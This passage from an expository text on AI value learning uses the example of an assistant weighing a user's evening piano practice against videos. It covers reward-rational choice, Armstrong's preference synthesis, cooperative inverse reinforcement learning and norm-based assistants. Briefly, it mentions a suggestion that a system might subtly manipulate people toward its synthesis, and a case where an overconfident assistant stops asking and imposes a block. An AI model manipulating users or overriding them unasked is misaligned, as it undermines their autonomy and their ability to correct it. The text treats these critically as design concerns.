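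The third question limits how much her own endorsement can settle. When the polite guest gives up 30 grams of cake, only he loses out, so his manners are his own business. If Mara practised at midnight and woke the neighbours, the assistant would have to consider what they wanted as well as her fondness for late practice.

A simple example shows how much the fourth matters. Suppose that removing a flaw improves Mara's life by 1 point a month for a year if she would be glad to lose it, and worsens it by 1 point a month if she would miss it. If she can restore the flaw after one month, a wrong removal loses 1 point and a right one gains 12. Trying the change is then worthwhile on average if the chance that she would be glad is above 1 in 13, or about 8%. If the change is permanent, a wrong removal loses 12 points, and the chance has to be above 50%.

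The 8% threshold is a reason to offer Mara a trial, but a poor reason to start one without asking. An assistant that made every change just above it would be wrong roughly twelve times for each time it was right. Mara might also resent the assistant's experiments even when they turned out well, because she cares who decides how she spends her evenings.

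## Combining conflicting evidence into one account of a person's values

Mara's assistant knows how she spends her evenings, what she says when asked, what she regrets and what she thinks on reflection. This evidence conflicts on how much she wants to practise, but the assistant has to turn it into a plan if it is to help her. The most direct way is to treat all of it as evidence about one hidden reward function.

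### Every kind of evidence as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, do this with the noisy-choice formula. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice, even when it doesn't look like one. For each kind of feedback, the learner needs the set of options the person chose from and a *grounding function*, a rule that translates each option into behaviour that a reward function can score. Suppose someone switches off a robot that is about to drive over a rug. Her options were to switch it off or to do nothing. The grounding function translates switching it off into the robot staying where it is, and doing nothing into the robot crossing the rug, so she has shown that she prefers the robot to stay put.

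Evidence that people give unintentionally can be interpreted the same way. If a carpet is spotless even though it leads where people want to go, they have probably been walking around it, and a robot should too. Considering the options a person had also prevents some overly literal readings. Someone who tells a robot not to go into the water could have told it to stay still, so she probably wants it to go somewhere.

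To combine several pieces of evidence, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities:

P(all the evidence | reward function) = product over all pieces i of [exp(βᵢ × value of the option chosen) ÷ sum of exp(βᵢ × value) over the options in set i]

Each kind of evidence can have its own choice precision β, so a learner can rely more on a careful demonstration than on a hasty click. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate reward function. A related method from Horter and colleagues (2026) gives every comparison of chatbot answers its own β.

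The set of options matters as much as β, and the learner often has to guess what the options were. Suppose three of Mara's six video evenings began after ten, when practising would have woken the neighbours. She had no real choice on those evenings, and she practised on four of the other seven. With β = 1, the learner would estimate from those seven evenings that practice is worth ln(4 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.288 more to her than videos, whereas from all ten it estimated that practice was worth 0.405 less.

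### The assumed honesty of an answer

Now suppose Mara could have practised on any of the ten evenings. Her record fits "prefers videos" and "tempted by videos" almost equally well, because the two models from earlier predict practice on 40.0% and 40.1% of evenings. If the assistant starts with equal odds, her record barely changes them.

It then asks her, and she says she wants to practise. Suppose she would say this with probability 0.5 if she preferred videos and 0.9 if they tempted her. Then

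P(tempted | her answer) = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64%

Her choices don't affect this figure, which depends on how honest the assistant assumes she would be. The probability of temptation would be 82% if the assistant assumed a 20% chance that a Mara who preferred videos would claim to want practice, and would stay at 50% if it assumed a 90% chance.

Adjusting β for speech isn't enough to represent this kind of dishonesty. Errors in the noisy-choice model are random, so if Mara preferred videos, the probability of her saying she wanted to practise would be below one half at any positive β. But people also shade their answers to look good, as the visitors to Fort Sumter apparently did when an interviewer asked what they would pay. The assistant could allow for this by adding a bonus to the value of whichever answer sounds diligent. With β = 1 and a bonus of 0.4, the two probabilities become 0.50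 and 0.92, close to those above. The assistant can't work out the size of the bonus from Mara's evenings, so it has to rely on research about other people or on a normative assumption.

### Repeated answers and useful questions

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the pieces of evidence are *conditionally independent*, meaning that if the assistant already knew Mara's reward function, one answer would not help it predict the next. If it asks the same question five times and she gives the same answer each time, the formula raises the probability of temptation to 95%. But if she is only repeating herself, the last four answers add nothing, and the probability should stay at 64%. Her morning regrets may not be independent of her answers either, since both could come from the same wish to be someone who practises.

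The assistant can also use the model to choose what to find out next. Jeon and colleagues suggest picking the kind of feedback with the highest *expected information gain*, or how much the reply should reduce the assistant's uncertainty. Here, one bit of information would settle which of the two explanations is right.

| Next piece of evidence | Chance of practice if she prefers videos | Chance of practice if she is tempted | Expected gain |
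|---|---|---|---|
| What she does on another ordinary evening | 40% | 40% | 0 bits |
| What she commits to on a Sunday | 40% | 77% | 0.10 bits |
| What she says when asked | 50% | 90% | 0.15 bits |

Asking her the question is the best choice at first. After that, observing another Sunday is probably better, because she makes a fresh commitment each week but may repeat her answer if asked again. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most useful early, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were most useful later, for fine-tuning. A learner can also subtract a penalty for the person's time from the expected gain.

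People often decide what kind of feedback to give, and this decision is evidence too. Jeon and colleagues call it a *meta-choice*. If Mara deletes the nine o'clock reminder when she could have moved it to ten, she probably objects to being reminded rather than to the hour.

They warn that if the model of the person is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. Mara's assistant faces a deeper difficulty, because pooling assumes that one reward function lies behind all the evidence. With enough data, the assistant will usually become confident in one of its candidate reward functions, even if Mara's wishes when tired and when rested are both genuine, unless one of the candidates allows for that.

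### Building values from partial preferences

Armstrong doubts that people have a consistent reward function to discover, and proposes constructing one. He set out a first version in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018) and a fuller one in a June 2019 research agenda. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The AI system makes most of the inferences, but people have to supply the right assumptions and the method for combining the results.

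Armstrong starts from *partial preferences*, the comparisons a person makes in her own mental models between situations that differ in one respect. Someone who avoids an alley because she might get mugged has compared being mugged with not being mugged and ignored nearly everything else. Armstrong admits that treating such thoughts as preferences is a normative assumption. This assumption gets around the impossibility theorem by using what happens inside a person's head as well as her behaviour. Someone then has to work out which of her brain states represent "alley" and "mugged".

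The system weights each partial preference by how strongly the person holds it, groups similar ones and extends them to new situations. It also separates wishes from false beliefs. Suppose a man wants to date someone because he expects the relationship to make him happy and respected. The system records that he wants happiness and respect, and steers him away from the relationship if his expectation is wrong.

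Meta-preferences then change the weights. In the 2018 version, each one endorses or disowns other preferences to some degree, and a preference's final weight can't fall below zero:

final weight = the larger of 0 and [own weight + sum of (weight of each meta-preference × its endorsement)]

Suppose Mara's wish to watch videos when she is tired has a weight of 0.7, and her wish to practice has a weight of 0.5. She also wishes that tiredness didn't decide her evenings. If this meta-preference has a weight of 0.5 and an endorsement of −0.8 for watching videos when tired, the weight for videos falls to 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.3, and practice wins. If the meta-preference has a weight of only 0.2, the weight for videos falls to 0.54, and videos still win. Weights can't fall below zero, so disowning a wish doesn't count as wanting its opposite. In Armstrong's example, a man who says he isn't worried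 about his body weight may cancel his wish to be slim, but he hasn't said that he wants to be fat.

This is less strict than the scheme in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, where higher-order preferences always overrule lower ones. That scheme defines a bias as something the person disowns, which can be a factor that affects their decisions, such as prejudice, or a failure to meet a standard, such as sticking to a plan. An assistant following it could treat Mara's choices to rest when tired as mistakes only if she objected to the influence of tiredness.

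Meta-preferences can also endorse one another in a circle. Suppose Mara values discipline and consistency with a weight of 0.5 each, and each fully endorses the other. A naive calculation would raise both weights forever. Armstrong's method puts the preferences in order, lets each one change only those that come after it, and averages the results over all orders. Whichever comes second gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 while the first stays at 0.5, so each averages 0.75.

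Some preferences don't exist until someone asks about them. Armstrong imagines a person with no opinion about liposuction who would oppose it after hearing that "lazy people can cheat" this way, but accept it after hearing that "efficient people can optimise". He would average the opinions she might form in futures where she thinks about the subject without undue influence. He says defining those futures is critical but leaves it for later work.

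Extending a preference to new situations can also fail because its concepts stop making sense there. Stuart Armstrong calls this *model splintering* in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on an AI safety podcast. He compares it to physicists giving up the ether but still having to carry their older results into a new theory. If Mara bought a piano that quietly corrected her fingers as she played, the assistant would have to decide whether an hour of playing it still counted as practice.

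### When to add and when to take the minimum

Armstrong adds most preferences together, multiplied by their weights. He values reducing poverty and reducing the risk of human extinction, and he wouldn't mind if the sum led him to work only on whichever did more good. But he also values being generous and reading interesting books, and would object to a plan that made him give up either one completely. He calls preferences about what sort of person to be *identity preferences*, and would combine them with the smooth minimum, which lets the lower score count for more. For two scores A and B, a simple version that leaves out the weights is

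smooth minimum = (e^(−A) × A + e^(−B) × B) ÷ (e^(−A) + e^(−B))

Suppose Mara wants to be a skilled pianist, with a weight of 0.6, and someone who takes life easily, with a weight of 0.4.

| Schedule | Skill | Ease | Weighted sum | Minimum | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice every evening | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| A mixture | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The weighted sum ranks practice every evening highest because the gain in skill outweighs the loss of ease. Both kinds of minimum rank the mixture highest, and the mixture is much closer to what she wants on reflection.

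One weakness of the minimum is that its ranking, unlike the sum's, depends on where each scale starts. If the assistant measured ease from a lower starting point, adding 0.6 to both ease scores, they would become 0.7 and 1.05. The minimum would then be 0.7 for daily practice and 0.6 for the mixture, reversing the ranking. Daily practice would still have the higher weighted sum, by 0.10. Armstrong recognises that the method needs a natural zero for each preference and suggests taking it from how the person sees her present situation. But people can see a situation in more than one way, and Mara could reasonably start from either the six easy evenings she has now or the two she would insist on keeping.

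### Objections to the synthesis

Charlie Steiner, who also writes on value learning, pointed out that if this method works as intended, there are no "actual preferences" left to check its result against. People are clusters of atoms, and they have preferences only under some model of them. Once designers have chosen the model and the method, the person's preferences are whatever the method produces. Steiner finds this liberating, and thinks the aim was always to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong agrees, which is why he speaks of constructing a person's values rather than learning them.

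This makes it hard to say when the method has failed. Armstrong relies mainly on the hope that a synthesis would avoid outcomes people easily recognise as disasters. For example, a system might otherwise end all close relationships because they sometimes cause pain, but most people's strong preferences against total loneliness would count against that plan. This is reassuring about catastrophes, but it doesn't help much with Mara's schedule, because practising every evening wouldn't be a disaster.

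Mara's reaction to the result would be a natural test of it, but people often reject a conclusion about what they want simply because someone else reached it. Armstrong calls this the "You're not the boss of me!" problem. He has suggested involving people in building the synthesis to win their support. He has also suggested that a system with a fairly safe synthesis might subtly manipulate people towards it. Manipulation would ruin the test, because Mara's agreement would not be evidence for a conclusion the assistant had steered her towards.

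Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, worries that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Suppose Mara values idle evenings with a weight of 0.6 but has absorbed the belief that a serious person never wastes an evening. If this meta-preference has a weight of 1 and an endorsement of −0.8 for idleness, the formula reduces her wish for idle evenings to zero. Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give preferences more weight than meta-preferences. This would protect Mara's idle evenings, but the designers would have to decide which meta-preferences were bad, a judgement the scheme was supposed to leave to the person. Dai also described a philosopher who wants to work out his values by doing philosophy. To respect that wish, the system would have to learn to do philosophy well, which nobody knows how to teach it.

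In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), Steiner suspects that Armstrong's scheme has too many hand-designed parts. He compares it to image recognition, where researchers spent years designing parts of their systems by hand before much larger systems that learned their own parts did better. He also distrusts what people say about how to reason about their preferences, because following it literally would often be disastrous.

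Armstrong accepts that his starting rules are somewhat arbitrary. He compares them to giving a racing car designer four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, and expecting most of the rest to change. He hopes that different rules will lead to similarly acceptable results. But in Mara's case, the choice between a sum and a minimum decides whether she gets any idle evenings. Her meta-preferences could change the rule, but the system would first have to combine them using another rule that the designers chose.

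A reader of Steiner's critique suggested a more modest procedure. The system would look for every reasonable way to extend what people had told it, find cases where these extensions disagreed, and ask people about them. Steiner doubted that people could answer reliably about situations far from ordinary life, but the suggestion is more promising for questions about everyday situations.

### An assistant that asks and defers

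*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, makes asking about a person's values part of an AI system's task. The person and the system play a game in which both are scored by the person's reward function, but only she knows what it is. The system therefore gains by learning from her, and often by letting her overrule it while it is unsure what she values.

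Suppose Mara's assistant is considering a block on videos for Thursday evening. The block is worth 2 to her if videos tempt her and −4 if she prefers them. The assistant puts the chance of temptation at 64%. If it asks first, it does what she says. If videos tempt her, she would accept the block 90% of the time if the assistant asked on Sunday, but only 40% of the time if it asked on Thursday, with the phone in her hand. If she prefers videos, she would accept the block by mistake 10% of the time on either day.

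| What the assistant does | Average value to Mara |
|---|---|
| Blocks videos without asking | −0.16 |
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Asks on Thursday evening | 0.37 |
| Asks on Sunday | 1.01 |
| Asks a Mara who never makes mistakes | 1.28 |

Asking Mara is better than acting on a guess, even though her answers are imperfect. But the assistant would ask less as it became more confident. If it had reached 95% by counting the same answer five times, it would value an immediate block at 1.70 and a question on Sunday at 1.69, so it would stop asking. If the true probability was still 64%, the block would leave her slightly worse off on average. So the assistant's uncertainty protects Mara only if it matches the quality of the evidence.

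*Learning (meta-)preferences* raises a more basic objection. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person knows her reward function and tries to maximise it. When her words and actions conflict, the system could conclude that either one shows what she wants, and according to the essay, nothing in the design favours one over the other. In the table, asking on Sunday has the advantage only because Mara is assumed to be more reliable then. An assistant built on the opposite assumption, that she is more reliable when tired, would ask on Thursday.

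Meta's CLEAR system, which Guo and colleagues described in 2026, lets people correct its list of their interests, which is a limited form of this approach. That works well for topics, which people can judge quickly. Mara could remove "cookery" from such a list, but she couldn't use it to explain that she likes a cookery video after practising and regrets the third one in a row.

### Norms for a good assistant

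Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant, however well it learns them. In their model of how people construct preferences, a person first *evaluates* the options by each value separately, then *commensurates* the values, weighing them against each other where she can, and then decides. Sometimes she can't weigh them. Someone choosing between staying in a poor democracy and moving to a rich country without political freedom may think that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good either.

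A single reward function can't represent such a gap, because it must either score two options equally or rank one above the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore accept reward functions only for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against price. An assistant that helps someone over years should instead follow the norms of its role. It still has to learn what that person wants, but how it should use that knowledge is a separate question.

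Some work on this problem describes how a good assistant would act in several situations that earlier methods handle badly. The assistant admits that it may be wrong about what a user wants, and doesn't assume that what she prefers in one setting holds in another. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her understand them and leaves the decision to her. It can put her values ahead of an immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people, so it may refuse to help her harm someone.

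For the two schedules in the table, such an assistant could tell Mara that practising every evening would make her a better pianist but leave almost no room for rest, while the mixture would give her moderate amounts of progress and rest. It would leave the ranking to her, without adding the scores or taking the minimum. She might rank the schedules at once, or need a few weeks to find out how she feels. This is probably the best way to handle a real conflict between her values. It helps her less if she already knows on Sunday what she wants but drops it by Thursday.

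Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest distinguishing lapses from preferences by treating people as *resource-rational*. On this view, many apparent errors are sensible ways to save time and effort, such as following a habit instead of making a new plan. An observer can use this to judge which mistakes are likely, and should give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. They say this may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because it favours explanations in which people mostly act sensibly. This approach would favour Mara's considered view. But it might also treat a quick decision to rest after a long day as a good use of limited energy, so it doesn't settle what her tired choices mean.

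Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argued in 2024 that training on human ratings already teaches norms more than preferences, because raters usually judge answers by standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness. They counted such training as a step towards their ideal, along with written principles for chatbots and the moral graph of Klingefjord and colleagues. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude goes further in this direction by setting out how an assistant should treat its users.

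However, the norms for a role are clear only if the role is clearly defined. A strict piano coach and a discreet secretary can both be good assistants, but on Thursday evening the coach would hold Mara to her plan and the secretary would leave her alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to agree on different standards for different systems. Mara could then choose a coach for some evenings and a secretary for the rest. But she might choose the coach for Thursday and then, when Thursday came, want the secretary instead.
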